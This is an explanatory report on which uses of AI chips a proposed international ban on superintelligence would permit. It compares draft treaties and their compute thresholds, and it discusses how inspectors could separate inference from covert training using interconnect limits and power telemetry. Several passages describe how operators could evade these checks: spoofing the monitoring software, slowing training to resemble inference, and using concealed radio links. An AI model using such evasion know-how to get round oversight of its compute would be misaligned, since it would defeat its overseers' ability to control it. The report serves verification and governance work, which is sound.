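# Permitted uses of AI chips held in inspected facilities under a ban on superintelligence

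## What would a ban leave running, and why gather the chips?

Artificial superintelligence is AI that would be substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Some researchers want governments to prohibit its development until someone can show how to build it safely, because they expect that people could not control it and that it might kill everyone. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for such a prohibition. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, drafted a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It has fifteen articles and a coalition led by the United States and China. This 2025 draft agreement would stop the training of more capable general models but leave most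 of the world's AI hardware running, in declared data centres under continuous inspection. This raises the question of what the hardware may be used for.

No such ban is in force, and the United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have turned down milder ideas. In September 2026, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for a coordinated slowdown. President Trump replied that the only guardrail the country needs is a "strong and smart" president, while China's Foreign Ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering" (Forlini, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown*, 2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue in November (Wu, *China and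 the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026), but their summit produced no major breakthrough. Amodei concedes that a US-China limit that each side could verify may be out of reach (Hsiao, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, 2026).

### Chips, weights and operations

An AI chip is a processor suited to training and running AI models, such as a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) or one of Google's TPUs. When someone asks a chatbot a question, AI chips in a data centre compute the reply. Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, whatever chips supply it. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one NVIDIA H100, which performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, that is 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

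The chips run AI models. The core of a model is its weights, the numbers (sometimes trillions of them) that determine its output for a given input. A phone keyboard that suggests "you" after "thank" uses a small set of weights that give "you" a higher score than "yacht".

Training is any computation that changes the weights. To build a spam filter, a developer runs millions of labelled emails through a model, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights so that the next guesses are slightly better. Post-training is further training of a finished model. A hospital might train a working chatbot on a few thousand discharge letters so that its drafts follow the hospital's format. Inference is running a finished model to get outputs, without changing its weights. A phone app does this when it translates a menu.

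A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as multiplying 1.5 by 2.4. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a three followed by 24 zeros. The 2025 draft agreement sets two main limits on training. It requires oversight above 10^22 FLOP, the monitored threshold, and bans training above 10^24 FLOP, the strict threshold.

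### Why spare the hardware

The same chips can train new AI models and run existing ones. Destroying them would therefore end current services as well as prevent the training of new models. Scher and colleagues want to keep those services, including the existing versions of ChatGPT.

Some of those services would be very hard to end anyway. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them for anyone to download. Under the draft, people could go on running these models. A lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on post-training any model older than the agreement is meant only to prevent large modifications.

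Access to chips is also a reward for joining. Under the draft, sales of AI chips between member states have a presumption of approval, and sales to outsiders have a presumption of denial. This gives a country with no chip industry and no prospect of building superintelligence a real reason to sign, because it would get a legal supply of chips. The incentive looks weaker for the United States and China, which already have chips and would be accepting limits on them. It is also weakened a little because outsiders could still rent chips inside member states over the internet, under monitoring, unless the coalition chose to forbid that too.

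Keeping the hardware leaves a short breakout time, which is the time a state would need to build superintelligence once it decided to defy the ban. A government that expelled the inspectors would still have its chips and could start training quickly. If the coalition had dismantled both the chips and the supply chain behind them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, and some people prefer destruction for that reason. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but doubt that it justifies shutting everything off, because they consider it feasible to track chips and verify their use. Their case for permitted uses therefore depends on verification working. Where inspectors cannot get sufficient assurance about a set of chips, the draft requires the operator to power them off and inspectors to keep confirming that they stay off. It would also let the governing council cap yearly chip production,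 so that replacing worn-out chips does not turn into stockpiling.

### Why gather it, and how

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make another, but chips are harder to get. NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. With so few suppliers, a coalition can hope to count the chips. It would still not know what they are computing, and Scher and colleagues think that owners could get around today's remote monitoring. They therefore want inspectors on site, at least until better technology exists. Inspectors can cover only a limited number of sites, which is a reason to gather the chips in fewer places.

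Gathering the chips also has a military purpose, because if a state breaks out of the ban, the others know where its chips are. The draft's current commentary says consolidated hardware is easier to "surveil and disable if necessary", where an earlier version had "surveil and strike in a crisis of confidence". Signing would expose a government's chips in this way, which it may find harder to accept than the inspections.

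The rules in Article V of the draft apply to any "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. The latest version adds a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of 16 H100s, which would cover collections of slower chips that can still hold a large model. Chips count together if they sit in the same place, if the links between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if their owner has networked them to work together on a job. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify, and so would every supercomputer. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would come near the limit. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory owns.

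Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state must find all such clusters on its territory and move them into facilities it has declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the draft's inspectorate. By the same deadline it must submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, connections to one another and, where available, serial numbers, which it must then update at least every 90 days. Owners keep title to their chips. A laboratory with two dozen chips would send them to a declared data centre and keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do with rented machines.

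Other rules keep the register accurate. Before moving chips, a state must give 14 days' notice and wait for the inspectorate's approval. Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until the inspectorate certifies their destruction, so an owner cannot write chips off on paper and keep them. If a state has too many sites to monitor, the inspectorate can require it to merge them. New chips are tracked from the factory until they are installed in a declared facility.

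The 120-day deadline is ambitious, and Scher and colleagues discuss a staged alternative. It would cover data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones afterwards. Inspectors could build up their capacity gradually, but states would have more time to hide the smaller clusters.

### What sixteen chips can do

The limit of 16 makes sense only alongside the limits on training. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for much of AI training. At 8 bits, sixteen H100s can together perform at most about 3.2 × 10^16 operations a second. Chips in real training runs spend part of their time waiting for data, so Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilisation in their cost estimates, which leaves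 1.6 × 10^16. At that rate, a training run of 10^22 operations takes a little over a week, and one a hundred times larger takes about two years.

| Size of training run (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitored threshold | 7 days |
| 10^23 | Ceiling for post-training older models | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 | Strict threshold | 2 years |
| 3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 | 6 years |
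| 10^25 | Level that about 30 models had passed by 2025, according to MIRI | 20 years |

Under the draft, a run's size is the number of operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so working in 8-bit numbers does not reduce it.

A lawful private cluster is thus too slow to reach the strict threshold in any commercially useful time, but it can pass the monitored threshold in its second week without an inspector on site. In six months it would reach about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a quarter of the banned amount. Between the two thresholds, the draft depends on owners of small clusters to report their own runs, and on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to notice when they do not. These figures apply to a single cluster, which is why the draft forbids owners to network small clusters into a larger one and restricts research on training across scattered sites.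 Its drafters describe their numbers as best guesses and say the limit might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents. They chose a higher limit to start with because smaller clusters are harder to find.

The limit would also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, work that takes 16 H100s today would take about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and a fifth of one after four years. By MIRI's comparison, a fifth of an H100 is within the range of an ordinary PC, and no inspectorate could gather all the ordinary PCs. The draft restricts research on more efficient training for this reason, and if that restriction failed, the consolidation rules would no longer serve their purpose within a few years.

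### Three tests for a permitted use

Once the chips are in known buildings with inspectors inside, somebody has to decide which jobs may run on them. Any candidate job has to pass three tests.

Existing models can be misused without any new training run. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon, for example, needs only a model that will answer. AI companies already monitor inference for such requests, though Scher and colleagues are unsure how comprehensive that monitoring is. The ban is meant to prevent superintelligence, so a treaty could leave this kind of misuse to ordinary law. But it would be awkward for international inspectors to certify a facility where it was happening.

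Inspectors must be able to tell a permitted use apart from banned work, so even a harmless job fails this test if a forbidden training run would look the same to them. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs far more data traffic between chips than inference does, and inspectors can measure and even limit that traffic. Gathering the chips helps most with this test because it puts the cables and power lines within the inspectors' reach.

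The results of permitted inference may help banned work. For example, a researcher could ask an existing model to devise a more efficient training method. The job harms nobody directly, and inspectors can correctly identify it as inference, yet the answer may bring superintelligence closer. Scher and colleagues wrote that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much, and that verifying what a model is used for would be much harder than detecting the creation of a new one. They also warned that the task would grow harder the longer capabilities advanced before an agreement. A year later, Amodei cited the drastic speed of AI progress since roughly the summer of 2026 as a reason for slowing down, so the 2025 assessment can't be assumed to still hold. Keeping the chips in an inspected building offers little protection against this use, because the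 results leave the building as ordinary text and code.

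## Which uses would the existing proposals allow?

Proposals to limit AI differ widely in what they would leave running. The strictest would shut down every large cluster of chips, while the loosest would only encourage companies to shift computing power from AI research to serving customers. The 2025 draft agreement, which falls between these, would ban large training runs, require supervision of medium-sized ones and leave small ones unrestricted. It would also let people keep running the models they already have.

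### What the 2025 draft agreement permits

Under the draft, operators may keep running models that existed before the agreement took effect, whatever their size. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, five times the strict threshold. Nobody could lawfully train such a model from scratch, but a law firm that already uses it to summarise contracts could continue to do so. The draft sets no general limit on the amount of inference, but it does restrict its purpose. According to MIRI's summary, inspectors must be able to confirm that chips are not being used for prohibited training or research. A start-up, for example, could not use gpt-oss-120B to look for a much cheaper way of training general-purpose AI.

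The cut-off is the day the agreement takes effect, so a later agreement would permit newer and stronger models. Scher and colleagues accept that a ban would also need controls on inference if, by that day, developers had trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or substantially automate AI research.

Developers may train new models below the monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP without reporting the run or asking permission. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Training a model with 9 billion weights on 180 billion tokens would therefore fall just under the threshold. Scher and colleagues consider this level acceptable because models trained at that scale have so far appeared harmless.

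A training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP requires a report to the inspectorate with the training code and an estimate of the computing needed. The inspectorate's staff also get supervised access to the training data. They might read it at the training facility, with every access logged, so that health records or trade secrets do not leak. The run may use only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the inspectorate maintains. During the run, inspectors can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can pause the run if they find something alarming.

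Post-training has a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. Most everyday customisation would stay far below even the threshold for monitoring. Suppose a hospital trains an existing model with 70 billion weights on 5,000 discharge letters of 1,000 tokens each. By the same rule of thumb, that takes about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, nearly 5,000 times less than that threshold. The inspectorate can also exempt named kinds of work, such as medical models or self-driving cars.

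Limits on computing would not be enough by themselves, because better methods can make a model more capable with the same number of operations. Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts several kinds of research:

- methods that would significantly raise the capability of general-purpose systems, or dramatically cut the computing they need
- methods for training across scattered sites, or for slipping under the thresholds
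- more powerful or efficient AI chips, and better ways of making them

A division of the inspectorate would classify each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, meaning that it may continue under monitoring and review. States may not assist prohibited research in any way, including by hosting it or supplying chips for it. One customer's work in an inspected data centre could therefore put a state in breach of the agreement. Research on a specific application remains unrestricted as long as it does not advance general cognitive abilities. The draft's examples include drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks.

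### Who approves a training run

An Executive Council governs the agreement, and at first its only members are the United States and China. Both must agree to any council decision, and either can veto the inspectorate's decisions. Scher and colleagues kept the council small because they regard these two countries as the only essential parties, and because a small group can change the rules quickly.

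Under MIRI's proposal, a training run in the middle band would also need approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If a Brazilian university wanted to spend 5 × 10^22 FLOP on a model of crop diseases, an inspector from either the United States or China could block the run.

The latest draft is inconsistent about runs between the two thresholds, but Scher and colleagues clearly intend to require approval. The body of the paper requires it, as does MIRI's summary, and the 2026 conference version repeats that coalition authorities must approve and monitor such runs. The draft's commentary still recommends "reporting but not approval", but that sentence also appears in an earlier draft with a different procedure and seems to have been left in by mistake.

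The earlier draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, and is on the book's website. It has the same thresholds, but it would create an international agency under a council of fifteen states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so no single country would have a veto.

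Under the book's draft, a state would report a middle-band run before starting it, and could begin if the agency had not replied after 30 days. The agency could extend this period by sending a notice, with no limit on the number of extensions, though states could appeal against excessive delay. It could also refuse a run if its staff did not get enough access to the data. A carve-out could allow supervised training above 10^24 FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for a class of middle-band runs. It would require the approval of two-thirds of the council and a finding by the agency's head that the work was safe.

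The change matters most when inspectors are overworked. Under the book's draft, a backlog could let a risky run start before anyone had read the file. The newer draft reduces that risk, but a backlog would delay harmless runs. The newer procedure also lets each power obstruct the other's industry for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. An American inspector could delay a Chinese company's application during a trade dispute, and a Chinese inspector could do the same in return.

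The newer draft is more lenient about research, however. The book's draft bans more research, and its definition of the "methods used to create frontier models" covers everything from model architectures to ways of selecting training data. The newer draft keeps the definition but restricts a training method only if it would significantly improve general-purpose systems. It also adds the whitelist, so developers of medium-sized models would know in advance which methods they could use.

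### Stricter and looser proposals

Yudkowsky once proposed much stricter limits. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he called on governments to shut down all large GPU clusters and all large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He preferred to exempt models trained solely for problems in biology and biotechnology, but would drop the exemption if it complicated matters. Today's large chatbot services run on such clusters, so the shutdown would have ended most of them too. Scher and colleagues say they chose the more permissive option in their own draft to keep the benefits of existing models.

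In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes limits on training and on inference. He argues that AI systems are inherently unpredictable because they learn how to reach goals without explicit instructions. He would put a hard cap on the computation that goes into a model and limit how fast any one AI system may run, where a system can consist of several connected models and other software. He thinks the two limits together would probably prevent runaway superintelligence, but concedes that some powerful and dangerous systems might still be possible.

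Aguirre measures inference in operations per second. For a model running steadily, this is roughly the total speed of the chips it runs on, so a system that fully occupied 1,000 H100s would count as about 10^18 FLOP per second. MIRI's draft has no equivalent. It lets inspectors slow chips down, but only to help them tell permitted jobs from banned ones. This is a gap because a model can often solve harder problems with more computing power, even though its weights stay the same. Scher and colleagues list better use of inference among the innovations that could endanger their agreement.

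Aguirre's way of counting training is also stricter. In the appendices to *Keep the Future Human*, fine-tuning adds to the total of the model it starts from. The total for a distilled model, which is a smaller model trained on the output of a larger one, includes the larger model's training. Both MIRI drafts apply their thresholds to each training run separately, so a company could post-train an old model several times with each run under the ceiling, although inspectors would see the larger runs and could refuse them. Aguirre's method could prevent a hospital from making even a small change to a model already at the cap. He still expects a large industry under his limits, and *Keep the Future Human* describes continued training and use of smaller models.

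*A Narrow Path*, which the British campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, bases its rules more on what a system can do. It would prohibit AI that improves other AI, such as an agent that writes better training code for its successor, and AI that can break out of its environment. Developers would need a licence to train powerful systems and a valid safety justification to deploy a system. The developer of an ordinary translation service could presumably provide such a justification.

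The least restrictive idea comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. IFP responded in August with a report on what pacing could mean. Analysts would identify the kinds of automated research that carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving more customers, building applications like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, or studying how to make AI research safer.

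IFP's proposal is not a ban, and IFP expects that AI could still improve much faster under it than today. But the uses it prefers closely resemble those MIRI's draft would permit. IFP also objects to a ban on data centres, arguing that it would slow AI research but also prevent new chips from being used for other problems. Scher and colleagues make a very similar argument for keeping existing hardware.

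| Proposal | New training | Running existing models |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2023) | No large runs | Large clusters shut down |
| The book's draft | Free below 10^22 FLOP; up to 10^24 after a report and 30 days without objection | Allowed in inspected facilities |
| 2025 draft agreement | Free below 10^22 FLOP; up to 10^24 with American and Chinese approval | Allowed in inspected facilities |
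| Aguirre | Hard cap on each model's total, including earlier training | Allowed up to a maximum speed per system |
| ControlAI | Licensed, with bans on certain abilities | Allowed with a safety justification |
| IFP | Incentives to move away from risky automated research | Encouraged |

### Four kinds of rule

The rules in these proposals depend on how much computing a job uses, which technique it applies, what it is for, or what the resulting model can do. Most proposals combine several of these criteria, because each one alone misses something.

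A limit on the amount of computing is the easiest to write down and check, because inspectors can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the hours they ran. But the total is only a rough measure of danger. A model trained on video from self-driving cars may pass 10^24 FLOP and be good only at driving, while a cleverly trained general model may be more dangerous at a tenth of that. The draft's exceptions address harmless large training runs, but it can address dangerous small ones only through its other rules or by lowering the threshold.

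The whitelist regulates training methods, so inspectors can reject a medium-sized run that uses an unfamiliar one. Scher and colleagues would also treat a novel method as evidence that somebody had done restricted research. To apply the whitelist, inspectors need to read training code well enough to recognise a new method. They would also have to study the data, because choosing better examples can improve a model too. The list covers only runs above the monitored threshold, so a developer could test a new method in small runs that no inspector reviews. The research restrictions still apply to those runs, but somebody would have to notice them. A whitelist also delays harmless inventions. A chemist with a better way of predicting how molecules bind would have to wait for the inspectorate to add it to the list before training a medium-sized model.

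Rules about purpose protect the work that most people want to keep, but a method made for one purpose often serves another. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots, in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages. A reviewer at the time could reasonably have classed it as research on a specific application. Yet Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. They foresee embedding auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to tell from restricted research. Auditors would help catch restricted research that is deliberately disguised, but they would help less with an honest project whose results turn out to be useful elsewhere.

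IFP's plan has the same problem, because a company that moved its chips from research to inference could still use them to run a model that does research for a customer. IFP leaves open which activities the thresholds should cover.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to regulate capability directly, because the danger comes from what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Their draft therefore uses capability only as a check during and after training. The inspectorate may test new models and adjust the thresholds in response, but testing can miss an ability, or reveal it only after the weights exist. Direct regulation would also be hard because the draft's definition of superintelligence covers any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody can safely test for that. The draft instead presumes that anyone who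 exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

### How algorithmic progress loosens a fixed limit

A limit of 10^24 FLOP allows a more capable model each year if training methods keep improving. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* every year, after *t* years a run at the limit will match what a run *r^t* times larger would have achieved at the start. The 2025 draft assumes a factor of three, from the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. A later paper by Ho and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimates a factor of about six.

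| Years after the limit is set | Equivalent of a 10^24 FLOP run at threefold progress | At sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^27 |

At the higher rate of progress, sixfold a year, a lawful run would produce a model more capable than gpt-oss-120B within the first year. The effect on small runs is more worrying, because no inspector approves them. The monitored threshold is a hundredth of the strict one, and sixfold progress would close that gap in about 2.6 years. A developer could then train, without permission, a model as capable as any the strict threshold allowed when the agreement began. At threefold progress, this would take about 4.2 years.

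These figures are rough because they assume that a yearly average holds steady and that improvements found in large runs work equally well in small ones, which may not be true. Progress can also come in jumps, as it did with the transformer. The research restrictions are meant to stop this trend, and if they worked completely, the limit could stay where it is. But they would be hard to enforce fully, since a promising idea can start with a few researchers and commonly available hardware.

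The alternative is to keep lowering the limit to offset more efficient training, as Yudkowsky called for in 2023. Under the 2025 draft, the head of the inspectorate can change a key threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lasts only 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Either the United States or China could therefore block a lasting reduction, and each would have a commercial reason to do so.

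Lowering the limit over time would also restrict permitted work. To offset two years of sixfold annual gains in training efficiency, the strict threshold would have to drop from 10^24 to about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which would ban a previously lawful medical model that needed 10^23 FLOP. Its developers could not switch to the more efficient methods that made the reduction necessary, because those methods would not be on the whitelist. Unless they obtained a carve-out, they would have to meet the lower limit with older methods. A violator using the new methods, meanwhile, could reach the capability of the original limit on sixteen H100s in about three weeks instead of two years.

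## Can inspectors tell running a model from training one?

The 2025 draft agreement restricts training but puts no general limit on inference, so inspectors need to know which one a set of chips is doing. Companies and governments would be reluctant to show inspectors code, weights or customers' data. Researchers have therefore looked for differences that inspectors can measure from outside, mainly in the data that passes between chips and the power the chips draw.

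### Why training copies exchange gradients

In each step of training, the training program compares the model's outputs on one batch of examples with the right answers, then works backwards through the model to calculate a gradient for each weight. The gradient is how fast the model's error would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. If a weight in a spam filter has a positive gradient, raising it would make the filter worse, so the program lowers the weight a little.

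Training a large model takes more text than one group of chips can process in a reasonable time, so developers put a copy of the model on each of many groups and give each copy a different part of every batch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. Meta trained it mostly on groups of 128 H100s, which together processed a batch of 16 million tokens about every six seconds.

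Each copy produces gradients only from its own examples. If each group applied only its own gradients, the copies would diverge, and the developer would end up with many models, each trained on a small part of the data. The groups therefore exchange their gradients, average them and all apply the average, which keeps the copies identical.

Inference needs no such exchange. If a company runs fifty copies of a chatbot, one can answer a tax question while another writes a recipe, and neither depends on the other. The chips running each copy only have to receive users' text and send back answers.

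Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate how much traffic a group of chips needs for training and for inference, using DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. In training, each group sends one full set of gradients and receives another at every step. At two bytes per gradient, a set is about 1.3 terabytes, so a 10-second step requires about 2.7 × 10^11 bytes a second, which they round down to 10^11. For inference, they assume that each chip handles 10,000 tokens a second and that each token takes up two bytes, so a group of 72 chips needs 10,000 × 72 × 2 bytes, or about 1.4 megabytes, a second. On these figures, training needs roughly 100,000 times as much traffic.

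Scher and Thiergart's earlier calculation for Llama gave an even wider gap, with 131 gigabytes a second for gradients and 85 kilobytes a second for text. Both estimates rely on rough guesses about chip speed, but the gaps are so wide that an error of a factor of ten would hardly matter.

Developers can also split a single model's layers between groups, which then pass each other intermediate results for every token. This takes less data than exchanging gradients, but Scher and Thiergart estimate that it still takes at least 1,000 times as much as the model's input and output text.

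### Limiting the links between groups

In January 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed a "Fixed Set" while looking for ways to exempt some chips from American export controls. A Fixed Set is a small number of chips that have fast links to one another but are hard to connect to other chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes such a group as a pod, with fast connections inside and very limited ones to anything outside.

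Kulp's chips would leave the factory in fixed sets. Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea to chips that data centres already have. They suggested network equipment with a physical switch that gives a pod either a normal connection of 400 gigabits a second or a very slow one of 1 megabit a second. Inspectors could check the switch with cameras and occasional visits, without seeing any code, weights or data. This kind of cap on the data that groups of chips may exchange is called an interconnect limit.

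Current data centres have natural places to put a network limit. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes 72-chip racks in which very fast links connect the chips. One network joins the racks to each other, and a separate one connects them to the internet and to storage. A limit would have to cover both of these networks, but it could exclude the links inside each rack.

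Scher and Thiergart proposed a cap of 125 kilobytes a second in each direction for a pod of 128 chips. They allowed for training methods that cut the traffic by a factor of 10,000, which would bring Llama's 131 gigabytes a second down to 13 megabytes a second. The cap is about a hundred times lower than that, so even with those methods training would take roughly a hundred times as long. They describe the numbers as illustrative. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and found restrictions of this kind in five, including the 2025 draft.

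Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on real chips in July 2026, in a project supervised by Scher. They used two machines, each with two A100s (an older NVIDIA chip), joined by a single network cable. They trained two small language models across both machines, then ran existing models that produce text, images and video. A program on each machine measured the traffic.

| Job | Traffic between the machines |
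|---|---|
| Training | 1 to 3 gigabytes a second on average |
| Answering text queries | About 10 kilobytes a second on average |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second |
| Generating five-second videos | Below 1 megabyte a second, with long gaps between bursts |

The results for images and video were useful because Scher and Thiergart had feared that a limit might rule out such services. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose a limit of 1 megabyte a second, and all their inference jobs stayed within it once the models had loaded. At that speed, sending one set of DeepSeek-R1's gradients would take more than 15 days. Their monitor also detected a training run that used a low-communication method, because the run's occasional bursts of traffic were still far above inference levels.

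### From four chips to a data centre

The test used small models and only four chips, far fewer than a data centre has, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose the limit to suit their own equipment. They estimate that a busy 72-chip group running DeepSeek-R1 would need 1.4 megabytes a second for text alone, which is above the limit. Images would need far more. The 700-kilobyte peaks came from one request every two seconds, and a full rack could handle many more requests. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend tailoring the limit to the work a pod does. But a higher limit for images would also leave more room for covert training, so inspectors would need a way to confirm that the pod was making images.

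The monitoring program is easy to falsify because it ran on machines that the inspected party would control. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable" and say an average developer could hide a violation from it. An inspected facility could avoid this by using network equipment that the operator cannot alter. Amodo, an engineering company, has separately built a prototype that enforces limits with dedicated network processors. Inspectors would also have to rule out hidden connections. Scher and Thiergart worry about a concealed radio link as fast as a 5G phone's, and suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

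Capping a pod's connection speed also slows the loading of models. Before a pod can answer any questions, it has to receive the model's weights, which are about as large as a set of gradients. Under Scher and Thiergart's cap, loading Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days, so they would let operators switch to the fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending the weights through a server that the inspectors trust, which would check that the model is allowed before passing it on. Inspectors could keep the outgoing link slow even while a model loads, because loading only sends data into the pod, whereas gradients have to travel both ways.

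Better low-communication training methods could narrow the gap between gradients and text. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) rates caps on the bandwidth between AI sites and the outside world as probably ineffective, because capable developers could evade them too easily. But a limit on every pod inside an inspected building can be much stricter, and inspectors can physically examine the cables. Scher and Thiergart doubt that better methods will close the gap, but they expect inspectors would have to adjust the limits over time.

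### Training inside a pod

An interconnect limit does not stop a single pod from training a model on its own. How much this matters depends on the size of the pod, and large pods are better for inference. In 2024, some of the best models needed about ten chips just to hold their weights, and Scher and Thiergart thought groups of around 128 would run them much more efficiently.

Lucid Computing, which sells verification technology, has designed a system around pods of this scale in *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*. Each pod is a rack of 72 recent NVIDIA chips, just large enough to run the biggest permitted model. The paper's example is a model with 6 trillion weights, the company's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Network equipment caps each pod's traffic at 125 megabytes a second. A router also sends every request to a randomly chosen pod, so an operator who wanted two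 particular pods to work together would have trouble passing data between them. The pods could only answer requests, so if a chatbot needed to search the web or run code, a machine outside the pod would do it.

Lucid estimates that training a model ten times larger than Fable under these conditions would take at least 350 times as long as normal. Training needs several times as much memory as inference, so a single copy of the model would fill 36 to 71 racks, which would have to communicate constantly through the capped links. The estimates come from an appendix that Lucid generated with Claude, and the company has not yet built the system or tested it against anyone trying to evade it.

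Even if the estimates are right, the design suits a different kind of agreement. Lucid wants to stop companies from training models larger than today's, while the 2025 draft also bans far smaller new models. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the strict threshold, but the design's pods are much faster. The following times assume that a pod trains alone, without sending gradients outside. The H100s again run at 50 percent of their top 8-bit speed, and the rack figures use Lucid's assumption of 2.9 × 10^17 operations a second.

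| Size of training run (FLOP) | 128 H100s | Lucid's 72-chip rack |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22, the monitored threshold | 22 hours | 10 hours |
| 10^23, the ceiling for post-training older models | 9 days | 4 days |
| 10^24, the strict threshold | 3 months | 40 days |

A single rack could therefore reach the strict threshold in under six weeks without exceeding its interconnect limit. Smaller pods would help, and they could still run small models. But eight H100s cannot hold Llama 3.1 405B at its normal precision, so a facility that serves large models needs pods that are also capable of serious training. Lucid acknowledges that its design does not cover training within one pod, and would leave that to a later system that checks jobs by re-running them.

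Lucid's cap is also a thousand times higher than the one Scher and Thiergart proposed, because it leaves room for requests with many images. The cap is well above the 13 megabytes a second they estimated for low-communication training of a model like Llama 3.1 405B. For models of that size, which fit in one pod, the random router would have to be the main protection against several pods training together.

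### Reading power and chip telemetry

To detect training inside a pod, inspectors have to observe the chips themselves. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) listed whether this could be done reliably as an open question. Scher and Thiergart doubted that power draw would expose training by a determined state. In their example, chips are busy 40 percent of the time in training and 20 percent in inference. A violator could slow training until it looked like inference, and would need only twice as long or twice as many chips.

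Two groups tested the approach in 2026 and got better results than this suggests. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded nine of these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. They then trained a program called a classifier to separate training from all other work. The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time on 30-second recordings. It missed about 1 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work.

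The method works partly because calculating gradients takes about twice as much computing as producing the model's outputs. Training on a given amount of text therefore needs about three times as much energy as running the model on the same text. A violator can spread the extra energy over a longer time, but can't avoid using it.

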